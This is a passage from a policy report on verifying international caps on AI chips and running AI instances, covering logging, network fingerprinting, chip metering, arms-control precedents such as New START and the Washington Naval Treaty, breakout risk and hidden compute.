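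The paper gives two false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. Across a million honest tokens, the first would produce up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A company could accept either rate if it looked only for patterns of repeated alarms, but inspectors who planned to treat each alarm as a possible treaty violation would need to know which figure is right.

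Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the log is trustworthy and includes every answer. That is reasonable for a company protecting itself from thieves, but under a cap the company itself may want the count to be low. Rerunning can show that the declared model produced the recorded answers, but not that the company recorded all of them.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would compute a short fingerprint of all the data that passed through. Inspectors would receive only the fingerprints, and the company would keep the data. Later, the inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random, and the company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The company could not send false data, because changing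 even one character would change the fingerprint.

If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of detecting a company that misreported one record in a thousand. If the company misreported one in ten thousand, they would need about 32,000 checks for the same chance. Data centres that handle more traffic would not need more checks.

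Neither government would have to trust the other's equipment. Glass splitters in the optical cables would give each side its own copy of the signal, so both could confirm that the devices were working and that inspectors received only fingerprints. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Nobody has built one yet, and the design requires inspectors to make sure that the data centre has no other outside connection.

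These devices would monitor only the data entering and leaving the building. A chatbot session produces traffic with every message, but agents doing research for the data centre's owner may work together for days and send out very little. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. To count agents like these, inspectors would need to see the company's internal records or monitor the connections inside the data centre.

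### Usage records, spare capacity and metered chips

The large AI companies already measure how much their customers use. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record how many tokens the model reads and writes for each request. They also limit how much each customer may use. A company could therefore use its existing software to enforce a cap on its customers, once it knew which unit to count.

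The problem is proving the total to someone outside the company. Ansari examined 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that 15 have some commercial basis today. But those ratings apply only if the company running the models cooperates. None of the 20 would be adequate against a highly capable government that ran the models itself and wanted to mislead inspectors. That case matters most for an agreement between the United States and China.

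Inspectors could compare the company's figures with what its hardware can do. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that use cloud companies' billing records and activity logs to calculate how much computation each customer received:

*computation = peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips*

A customer that ran 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed would have performed about 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors can verify the number of chips and their peak speed, but the 40% utilization figure usually comes from the company's own software. If utilization were actually 20%, the total would be half as large. Cloud companies would also have to share information, because a customer may rent chips from several of them at once.

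Inspectors can also use the hardware count to work out how much capacity is unexplained. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this method for training, where a data centre accounts for its chips' time to show that too little is left over for a prohibited training run. The method could also work for instances. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips declares 1 million sessions, and inspectors know from tests that each chip can run 20. The declared sessions need 50,000 chips, so the other 50,000 could be running another million. If the company shows that 45,000 of these are off or doing other work, at most 100,000 sessions could be missing from its report.

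That limit depends on the speed of each session. The same 5,000 chips could run 500,000 sessions at a fifth of the speed. Inspectors could count the chips exactly and still be unsure about the number of instances by a factor of five, unless the agreement fixed a standard speed.

Aguirre's proposed metered licences, which stop a chip once it has used up its allowance, would avoid some of these problems. An H100 running at full speed performs about 2.6 × 10^21 operations a month. If an authority issued 50,000 licences of that size each month, the licensed chips could do no more work than 50,000 H100s at full speed, whatever the company recorded.

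Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include licences that work without an internet connection, and four include kill switches. Governments would also have to agree on who may order a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. The paper estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded in 2026 that meters built into chips were still not good enough for international agreements.

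Even a perfect meter would count operations instead of instances, so with better software the same licence would allow more sessions each year. A government willing to cap computation could accept this and skip most of the checks on models and answers, which a cap on instances would still require.

### Downloadable models

Many developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. A hospital or a student can run one of these models on their own chips without having to tell the developer, so there may be no company with a record of every session.

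Inspectors can rerun answers from a downloadable model without asking anyone for the weights. But they can't find out how many people are running it by asking the developer, and deleting the original doesn't stop people from running their own copies.

According to Astral Codex Ten, under Plan A the United States and China would stop companies from training new downloadable models after 2030 but would not try to track down existing ones. This might work reasonably well for a limit on capability, since the old models would gradually fall behind, but it would leave a permanent gap in a limit on quantity. People could keep running any number of the old models on chips that inspectors don't monitor.

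A cap on chips avoids much of this difficulty, because a chip in a registered data centre counts toward the total whether it runs a secret model, a downloadable one or nothing.

### Small clusters, home computers and private data

Smaller clusters use less power, employ fewer people and attract less public attention, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect both satellites and informants to find fewer of them. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical before the other parts of enforcement do. Their estimate of roughly a million unaccounted-for chips would mean 20 million sessions at the illustrative rate. That is 5% of what the world's chips could run, but far more than some of the national caps discussed earlier would allow.

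Phones, laptops and games consoles are a greater problem for an instance cap than for a limit on training. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one leading model on such devices would require linking 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could do that in secret. But unlinked devices can each run a separate copy of a small model. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model with 40 billion weights at half a byte each, and its owner can run the model without anyone's help.

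Models of that size are weaker than the leading ones, so a cap could exempt them. As small models improved, governments would eventually have to either widen the exemption or count sessions on people's own computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis, and Ansari treats it as a limit on what the methods can cover.

Some data centres also handle information that inspectors should not read. A hospital's sessions contain medical records, and a defence ministry's may contain war plans. The fingerprint system would help keep this information confidential, because a sealed facility could check the data without showing it to inspectors. But companies would still have to store conversations they might otherwise delete, and some customers pay for services that delete their data immediately, which leaves nothing to rerun. Military sites are likely to remain closed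 however good the technology is, so an agreement would have to exclude them or count their chips without checking what the chips do.

### Is this mass surveillance?

Several critics of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* said that tracking chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that governments already regulate many products this way and that most people never notice.

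Alexander mainly compares regulating chips to regulating controlled medicines such as Xanax, an anxiety drug. Pharmacies and the factories that make these medicines must register with the government and accept inspections. Plan A would apply similar rules to chip factories, chip buyers and data centres. Alexander argues that this would be easier than regulating medicines, because there are fewer chip factories and larger companies own them. The chip industry might go from about as heavily regulated as the average American industry to more heavily regulated than about 95% of them, and chips might cost a few percent more.

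The reply also points to monitoring that people already accept. Banks check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. OpenAI staff read some users' conversations and debated whether to contact the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Alexander finds it strange to accept these practices but object to a rule that companies must keep chips in secure buildings.

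This argument is largely convincing for a cap on chips. A chip registry would show that a company has 10,000 chips at a certain address, and inspectors would visit the building to count them. Neither would reveal what anyone had asked a chatbot. The rules could still be burdensome, and a government could misuse its power to switch chips off, but these problems are different from mass surveillance.

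The comparison with medicines becomes less reassuring when governments count instances. Alexander mentions that pharmacies must also enter each sale to a patient in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, and that this causes doctors and patients a great deal of aggravation. Counting sessions is more like keeping this database than inspecting a factory, because it requires a record each time someone uses an AI system, even if the record contains only the model, the time and the number of tokens.

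Checking the count would intrude more on privacy, because a verifier rerunning a sample of answers also needs the questions, and people ask AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not, and that the law on it is much less developed than the technology. Alexander, defending Plan A, says it calls for consumer AI services to keep none of their users' data. A government could meet that requirement under a chip cap, but it would be hard to meet under an instance cap that relied on rerunning stored conversations.

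Part of Alexander's reply still applies to large AI companies, because they already hold this information. OpenAI normally keeps records for 30 days to detect abuse, and Google's standard period is 90 days. If these companies reported only totals, and a sealed facility checked a small random sample, governments would learn little about any individual. The added privacy risk would come mainly from companies storing more data for longer, and from the possibility that a government would later demand to see it.

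The reply fails if the cap is supposed to cover every instance. Alexander says that Plan A would end downloadable models by stopping companies from training them, "not because anyone will check your computer to look for them". But a complete count would require someone to check home computers, since a downloaded model can run on one without contacting anyone. Governments could avoid this by counting only sessions in registered data centres and accepting an incomplete count.

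## What happened when governments capped numbers before?

Governments have put numerical limits on warships, missiles, nuclear warheads and driverless cars. They could usually count what they had limited, and large-scale cheating was rare. But countries and companies adapted by getting more out of each unit or building things the limit didn't cover.

### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building large battleships they could barely afford. In February 1922 they joined France and Italy in signing the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), better known as the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. It also banned new capital ships of more than 35,000 tons or with guns larger than 16 inches.

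The table gives the limits in tons. Its figures for cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships, come from EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, an article about a second treaty, signed in 1930.

| Country | Capital ships, 1922 | Aircraft carriers, 1922 | Heavy cruisers, 1930 | Light cruisers, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 | 192,200 |
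| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 | 100,450 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit | No limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit | No limit |

To apply a limit in tons, the five countries had to agree on how to weigh ships. They counted the crew, weapons and stores but not fuel or spare boiler water, so a navy could carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific without it counting towards the limit.

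The full text of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty at ibiblio, an online library, lists by name every capital ship each country could keep, including 18 for the United States, 22 for the British Empire and 10 for Japan. Each country had six months to make its surplus ships unfit for war, through steps such as removing the guns and ammunition, and another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets. It could normally replace a capital ship only after 20 years, and could start almost no new ones until November 1931. It also had to tell the other countries the start date, weight and main dimensions of each replacement.

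The treaty gave nobody the right to inspect ships. This hardly mattered for counting battleships, because each took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats and journalists could watch. Weight was harder to check, since other navies had no way to weigh the ships. Italy's Zara-class cruisers, for example, exceeded the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers by more than 10%.

The larger problem was legal: the treaty limited the size of each cruiser, destroyer and submarine but not how many a navy could build. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, each ship had to stay below 10,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 8 inches. Navies that could no longer compete in battleships began to build cruisers right up to those limits. The powers failed to agree on cruisers in 1927 and did not set the totals in the table until 1930. Even then, Japan built "light"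 cruisers with 6.1-inch guns and later refitted them with 8-inch ones.

The treaty also let each country build two large aircraft carriers from capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Carriers later decided much of the Pacific war and proved more important than the ships the negotiators had fought over hardest.

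Japan resented its smaller share and in December 1934 gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. On January 15, 1936, its delegates walked out of talks on a new one. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that few people seemed troubled at the time, because American and British leaders expected to win any naval race. The limits expired at the end of 1936. Because of them, the United States did not begin another battleship until 1937.

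### Missile silos and the warheads above them

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles in May 1972, in an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They counted launchers, the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles, but not the missiles or warheads.

*1972 SALT I* (1972) forbids the United States and the Soviet Union to start building more fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. This froze the totals at 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. At sea, the United States could go from 656 submarine tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if they dismantled a corresponding number of older launchers.

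The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with the SALT I Interim Agreement, and each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet*, 2022). The Soviet government had rejected inspections because it feared espionage, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023).

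Checking by satellite favoured counting launchers, because a satellite can photograph a silo but can't count the warheads on the missile inside. The United States also wanted to ban land-based mobile missiles because they would be hard to verify this way, but the agreement left them out. The Soviet Union had replied that neither side had any and that the freeze should not apply to them, according to a commentary on the agreement held by the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

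By then the United States had developed missiles that could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, says the United States had a five-year lead in this technology and concludes that the failure to restrict it seriously undercut the agreement. American briefing notes from the month of the signing, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), count the resulting growth in warheads as an advantage. The main land-based force, the Minuteman, would go from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos, since roughly 550 of its 1,000 missiles would carry three warheads each.

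According to the same notes, the United States had no plans to build more silos anyway. The freeze stopped a Soviet building programme and required the United States to give up little, which helps to explain why the Americans accepted it. But their advantage did not last, because the Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles from the mid-1970s. Soviet missiles were larger, so some could carry eight or ten warheads.

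Later agreements gradually moved from counting launchers to counting warheads. In 1974 the American and Soviet leaders agreed on a framework for the next treaty. It would allow each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could have multiple warheads, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The START treaty of 1991 assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, however many it really carried. The two governments did not agree to count the actual warheads on each missile until 2010, 38 years after they first limited launchers.

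### Counting warheads under New START

The 2010 treaty, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not ready for use (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018). The limit on launchers made it harder to keep a large reserve of spare launchers that could quickly be loaded with missiles.

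Each government told the other where its missiles, launchers and bombers were, and allowed inspectors to check. As Baker describes it, the hosts opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the objects underneath without learning how they were built. If the hosts had declared three warheads and the inspectors counted four objects, the declaration was false.

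Detailed declarations made false reports much easier to detect than a single national total would have. Baker notes that if Russia reports only how many missiles it has, a rival must know about many bases to prove the figure wrong, but if Russia reports the number at each base, a visit to one base may be enough. These arms treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, and New START allowed 18.

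The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side also had to keep stored missiles at specified places away from launch sites and label them with unique identifiers. An inspector who found a missile with an unlisted number, or the same number in two places, would have had evidence of a hidden stock.

The counting rule for bombers was much less exact. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association says a bomber could carry a maximum of 16 to 20. The U.S. Department of Defense explains that neither side still kept loaded bombers ready on the runway, so inspectors would normally have found no weapons aboard to count.

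Suppose a country had 40 such bombers and 1,510 warheads on missiles, putting it exactly at the limit of 1,550. If it then loaded 16 weapons onto each bomber, it would have 2,150 ready to use, but its official total would still be 1,550.

New START's warhead limit covered only deployed warheads, so a warhead moved into storage no longer counted. This is why two accounts of the treaty seem to contradict each other, though both are right. The State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* puts the warhead limit 30% below that of the previous treaty, from 2002. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the two countries could deploy almost as many warheads as before and that neither had to destroy any.

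Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but promised to stay within the limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe them for one more year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump called this "a good idea", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but apparently never answered. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limit on their deployed strategic weapons.

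### Driverless cars

Limits on driverless vehicles are closer to a cap on AI deployment, because each self-driving car is an AI system that can be counted. US federal law, California and Chinese cities provide useful examples.

American safety standards require cars to have equipment for a human driver, such as mirrors and windscreen wipers. A manufacturer can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for an exemption to leave such equipment out, but the law allows each manufacturer only 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. NHTSA granted the first commercial exemption for robotaxis on July 30, 2026, to Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles annually for two years.

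The limit of 2,500 vehicles is only one of several controls. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) explains that the exemption applies to eight safety standards and that NHTSA can issue "Operational Authorizations" and expand them as the technology matures. Zoox still needs permission from each state where it wants to carry passengers. These approvals let the authorities allow a fleet to grow in stages, which a flat limit does not.

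The federal limit is a weak cap on AI drivers. It restricts how many exempt vehicles a company adds each year, so Zoox could have 5,000 after two years, and ten companies with similar exemptions could have 50,000. It also applies only to vehicles that lack standard equipment. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, is unaffected because its cars have a steering wheel and pedals. In 2024 General Motors gave up the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, partly because of regulatory uncertainty, and planned to use an ordinary Chevrolet instead, which may have the same AI driver. Congress wrote the limit decades before robotaxis existed, to restrict cars without standard equipment, and it works reasonably well for that purpose.

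Politicians have tried to raise the cap for years. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise it in steps to 100,000, but the Senate never approved it. In July 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps", Mondaq reports. Two weeks earlier, NHTSA had warned developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. Members of Congress responded to the warning with a bill that would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards for operators. So even where the harm plausibly grows with the number of cars, politicians in Washington have favoured improving the cars over limiting their number.

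Numerical limits are still part of the debate, though. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would let companies earn money from driverless vehicles while still testing them, and would allow the transportation secretary to limit the number of vehicles in each jurisdiction (FreightWaves, *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*, 2026).

In August 2023, California limited how many driverless cars Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could run. A week after Cruise received permission to charge for rides in San Francisco at all hours, one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its driverless fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

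The department's limit on Cruise's cars is probably the nearest thing to a real deployment cap on AI. It restricted how many cars could operate at once. Every car ran the same software, and the department did not ask Cruise to change it first. The limit took effect almost immediately because Cruise only had to leave cars parked.

But halving the fleet did not prevent the next accident. On October 2 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her along the road. Cutting a fleet in half may halve the expected number of accidents, but it does not fix a flaw that all the cars share. Three weeks later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Regulators had lowered the number of cars to give themselves time to investigate, and then dealt with the flaw by withdrawing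 permission for the whole fleet.

Chinese cities have generally approved driverless cars one at a time, giving each test car its own permit and temporary number plate. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing each allowed the technology company Baidu to start with five cars with nobody inside. Two years later, Baidu had more than 400 in Wuhan.

The permits let Wuhan control how fast the fleet grew, but they didn't keep it small. The city wanted to attract the industry, so it kept approving more vehicles. An authority that approves AI capacity unit by unit could also keep approving more if it hopes to profit from the result.

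### What chips share with ships and missiles

The older limits worked partly because governments were counting things such as battleships and missile silos, which are large, take a long time to build and stay recognisable for years. The table compares these with a robotaxi, an AI chip and an AI instance.

| | Warship | Missile silo | Robotaxi | AI chip | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to an outsider | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Only the building around it | No |
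| Time to add one | Years | A year or more | Days, in an existing factory | Months | Seconds |
| Means of identification | Name and dimensions | Location | Number plate | Serial number | None that lasts |
| What can change after the count | Guns and armour, in a shipyard | Warheads per missile | Software | Software | Task, speed and model |

AI chips, like weapons, take months to make and can carry permanent numbers. Both features make them easier to track, so a chip registry is much like the lists of missiles that the United States and Russia exchanged.

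Chips are harder to monitor than missiles because they are much smaller. Baker recounts that in the 1980s and 1990s, the two countries watched the exits of three missile factories, sending 30 monitors to live nearby and check anything large enough to hold a banned missile. Monitors at a chip factory would have to look inside every box, because someone could carry several advanced chips out in a backpack. Monitoring factory exits was expensive and not very useful even for missiles, and New START dropped it.

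There are also far more AI chips than nuclear missiles and bombers. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, while the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips by Epoch AI's count. A single missing missile mattered a great deal, but a chip treaty could tolerate many missing chips if the total were large.

Nuclear material is a better match for AI chips, which are small and numerous. The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium from their power stations. Each country declares how much it has and where, and inspectors seal containers, install cameras and measure a random sample. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, less than the price of 4,000 H100 AI chips. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI chips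 in data centres would cost governments about the same as nuclear inspections, or less.

Under this system's original agreements, inspectors checked only the sites that governments declared, so they could miss secret work. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned the full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement. Governments later negotiated stronger rules that let inspectors follow up tips from intelligence agencies almost anywhere in a country. But each country has to accept these rules separately, and many still haven't.

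Inspectors would make the same mistake with chips if they counted carefully inside registered data centres but ignored the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think may be unaccounted for. Negotiators could avoid the IAEA's long delay by giving inspectors the right to visit undeclared buildings from the start, although this is the power governments are most likely to resist.

### Do the precedents show that AI caps are feasible?

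Supporters of AI caps can point out that bitter rivals agreed to limit the weapons they valued most and largely kept their word. Baker examined three groups of nuclear treaties: limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, bans on nuclear tests, and agreements by other countries not to acquire nuclear weapons. The strongest system of checks in each group, Baker found, has had no known major failure. Neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it had agreed to.

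That record is encouraging, but it contains few real tests. If nobody tried to hide hundreds of missiles, we can't be sure that the other side would have found them. Governments also tend to accept limits that require them to give up little. The United States agreed to freeze its number of missile silos when it had no plans to add any. American intelligence agencies thought that Russia would probably comply with the 2002 treaty even without good verification, because maintaining a larger arsenal was too expensive.

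Extra battleships and warheads brought in no revenue, but companies are competing to buy more AI chips, so even a cap that only stopped the number from rising would cost them a great deal. Nuclear power is a more relevant precedent because governments opened a profitable industry to foreign inspectors. Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their power companies at a disadvantage, so some nuclear-armed states volunteered to have the IAEA inspect their own commercial plants as well. The United States and China could make a similar offer on data centres if they wanted smaller countries to register their chips.

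Baker's conclusion covers only rules on training large models with specialised chips. Baker thinks the main obstacles could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame, provided engineers develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and governments start with a limited system they can later strengthen. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers used satellites alone before they let inspectors onto their missile bases.

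None of this depends on counting instances. The precedents therefore support a cap on chips reasonably well, especially one that begins with registration and a loose limit. They offer much less support for a cap on running systems, because no treaty has tried to count something its owner can create and delete within seconds.

### Does software make them irrelevant?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a version of the argument that arms control offers no lessons for software. Satellites and inspectors take physical measurements that any trained expert can confirm, while AI has no comparable method for detecting a harmful outcome before it happens. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

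This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models, because someone has to determine which models are dangerous. It is a weaker objection to a cap on quantity. Inspectors at a missile base counted the missiles and did not have to predict whether anyone would fire them. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise count chips without judging what the models might do.

Driverless cars also show that governments can limit software through the hardware it needs. Cruise could have copied its driving program a million times for almost nothing, but California halved the number of AI drivers on the road by limiting the company's cars. For an AI system that does office work, the equivalent hardware is the chip it runs on.

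A car holds one driver, but a chip can serve many AI instances. Missile launchers posed a similar problem after SALT I, when the number of silos stayed the same but the number of warheads multiplied. Weight eventually limited that growth to three warheads per Minuteman missile, and the United States took about five years to install them. If engineers doubled the number of instances per chip every year, that number would grow 32-fold in five years, and an operator could deploy each improvement with a software update.

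New START's solution of opening the container and counting would also be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear inspectors often give a day's notice, which is too little time for a country to quietly remove the warheads from a large part of its missile force. A company that knew inspectors were coming could stop half its AI sessions a minute before they arrived and restart them after they left. Inspectors would need continuous records instead of occasional visits, which is why so much of the research on checking AI concerns meters, logs and fingerprints of network traffic.

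Negotiators would also have to revise an AI cap much more often than they revised the old treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty provided for a conference on technical developments about eight years after it took effect, which made sense when a new class of battleship took that long to design and build. An AI cap would be badly out of date long before eight years had passed.

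## What happens if a government cheats or withdraws?

A government that breaks a deployment cap can quickly run more AI systems if it already owns the chips. It has the model and can easily copy the weights, so the only real delay is bringing idle machines into use. If the agreement instead limits how many chips a country may own, the government has to obtain more hardware first, which gives its rivals more warning.

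### How fast could a country break out?

Suppose a country owns 1 million H100-equivalents, and an agreement lets it run AI on 20% of them. At an illustrative 20 sessions per chip, it runs 4 million sessions. If it stops complying and uses all its chips, it can run 20 million, five times as many. In general, a country limited to a fraction *f* of its chips can multiply its sessions by 1/*f* when it stops complying, so a stricter cap allows a larger proportional increase. A country limited to 50% could double its sessions, and one limited to 5% could run twenty times as many.

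Copying the model would take little of this time. If each copy is 400 gigabytes and runs on eight chips, the 200,000 active chips hold 25,000 copies. Sending a copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes just over five minutes. If every group of chips that has the model repeatedly sends it to a group that doesn't, the number of copies rises to 50,000, then 100,000 and finally 125,000, so every chip has the model after about 16 minutes. Restarting the idle machines and their cooling would take longer, perhaps days if inspectors had sealed or disconnected them.

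In one week, the additional 16 million sessions would run for a total of about 2.7 billion hours. If each of those hours were worth an hour of a person's work, that would equal a year's work by 1.3 million people. A rival with idle chips could do the same, which would limit the cheater's advantage but also end the cap.

Under a cap on chip stocks, the same country might own only 200,000 chips and use them all. To reach 20 million sessions, it would need 800,000 more, which would cost about $32 billion. Even if its stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, growing fivefold would take about 18 months. Data centres also take time to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a record of about four months for one built for leading models, and 12 months for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale.

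Negotiators who preferred to cap use could slow a breakout by making owners scrap surplus chips, or store essential parts abroad.

### Hidden chips

A government could also stay in the agreement and secretly run chips that inspectors don't know about. In *Introducing Plan A*, AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

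The group's more detailed estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries act competently. The group is 80% confident that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project.

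In one branch of the scenario, a smaller, hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The project would have one chip for every 200 used in open research, which is the main reason the group expects it to progress slowly.

Even 1.5 million hidden chips would be less than 1% of a world total of 200 million, but a government could do a lot of harm by using all of them for cyberattacks or weapons research.

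A commenter on the group's estimates objected that 1.5 million H100-equivalents is a lot of computing power in absolute terms. The commenter estimated that a human brain needs about as much as one H100 provides, so a project with good enough algorithms might do the work of more than a million people. The commenter also asked what would stop the project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had banned. The group replied that algorithms spread to hidden projects much more easily than chips do, which is why Plan A holds back algorithms and lets the number of monitored chips grow.

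Plan A's openness would also help hidden projects. One of the scenario's authors estimates that if companies published all their research, hidden projects could use about 38% of the progress in AI. Under the strictest secrecy they could use about 7%, but outsiders would then see almost none of the information they needed to make decisions about safety. The same author estimates a chance of around 20% that, in the first ten years, a hidden project overtakes the projects covered by the deal or is on course to do so.

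### How long would the deal last?

AI Futures Project considers open collapse more likely than successful cheating. It gives an international slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 7% a year, and the chance of failure within twenty years would be 75%.

The risk of cheating might well fall over time. The largely favourable reviewer of Plan A expects reliable lie detectors for people to make the deal more stable, because a leader who planned to cheat would need an excuse to refuse the test. In the scenario, they arrive only in 2037, eight years after the deal.

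Scott Alexander expects a deal limiting AI to be temporary, citing New START's expiry and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which by Alexander's count barely lasted two years. Alexander thinks that if governments do nothing with the deal for fifty years, it will probably collapse and leave them where they started, so they should finish what they want to do with it within a decade or two.

### Computers within the rival's reach

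Plan A is meant to make breakout pointless by ensuring that a government that cheats would lose most of its chips. Larsen and colleagues call this "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles nuclear deterrence, except that each side threatens the other's data centres instead of its cities. The underlying aim is to make progress reversible, which 80,000 Hours lists as one of the plan's four principles.

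The United States would put nearly all the data centres it built after the deal in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would put its own in Canada. To keep running, the chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips before the other country could seize them. If an owner refused to destroy its chips, the other country could stop sending the messages and attack the site.

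Both countries would then fall back on reserves in "cold storage", which would roughly match their shares of computing power before the deal. One of the scenario's authors explains that the sites have to be so close to the rival because otherwise the owner might be able to defend them, the two countries might fight over them, or neither might bother to destroy them.

The host countries may not want this role. Friedman complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states that would bargain for money, technology and security guarantees. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because they are easy targets for the United States. Zvi doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the problem, provided the economics work out.

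Cheating or withdrawal could also lead to escalation. In the best case, the owners destroy their own chips without any fighting. In the worst case, the United States bombs a Chinese facility in Canada, a US ally, or China bombs an American facility in Mongolia, and two nuclear-armed governments have to decide how to respond. Building the sites far from cities and agreeing in advance on steps short of an attack would reduce this danger, but a government that expected an attack might move troops in early.

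### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes the main difficulties in responding to a violation. The victim might take several days to detect it or to destroy the chips, and by then the cheater might have finished its intelligence explosion or copied the weights and research elsewhere. The cheater could also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism or flown in troops to defend the site.

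Even a government that could respond to cheating in time might choose not to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own in retaliation, or it could keep them and race. Fear of retaliation stops countries from attacking each other with nuclear weapons, but here it would stop China from punishing the cheating, and the plan relies on governments being willing to do that.

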